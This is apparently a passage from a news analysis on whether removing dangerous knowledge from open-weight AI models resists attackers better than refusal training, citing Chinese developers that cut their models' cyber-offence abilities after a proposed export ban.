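This kind of protection should be harder for attackers to remove than a refusal. A model that refuses to write an exploit still has the ability, and a little fine-tuning can bring it out. If the model never learned something, an attacker has to find the missing material and train the model on it. However, much of hacking is ordinary programming and patient reasoning, which a developer could not remove without ruining the model for everyone else. The method might work better for a subject such as producing a particular pathogen, where more of the danger comes from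 specialised facts.

Removing such material can also hurt defenders, who need to understand attacks. Ding and Anderson report that recent models from Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba have weaker offensive skills but better defensive ones, so developers may be able to separate the two to some extent. Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Alibaba went further by withholding the weights of its latest flagship. These changes followed the Chinese commerce ministry's proposal in October to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, which gave the companies another reason to act besides concern about misuse. Their restraint will protect potential victims only if other developers of capable open-weight models do the same, because attackers can use whichever model suits them best.
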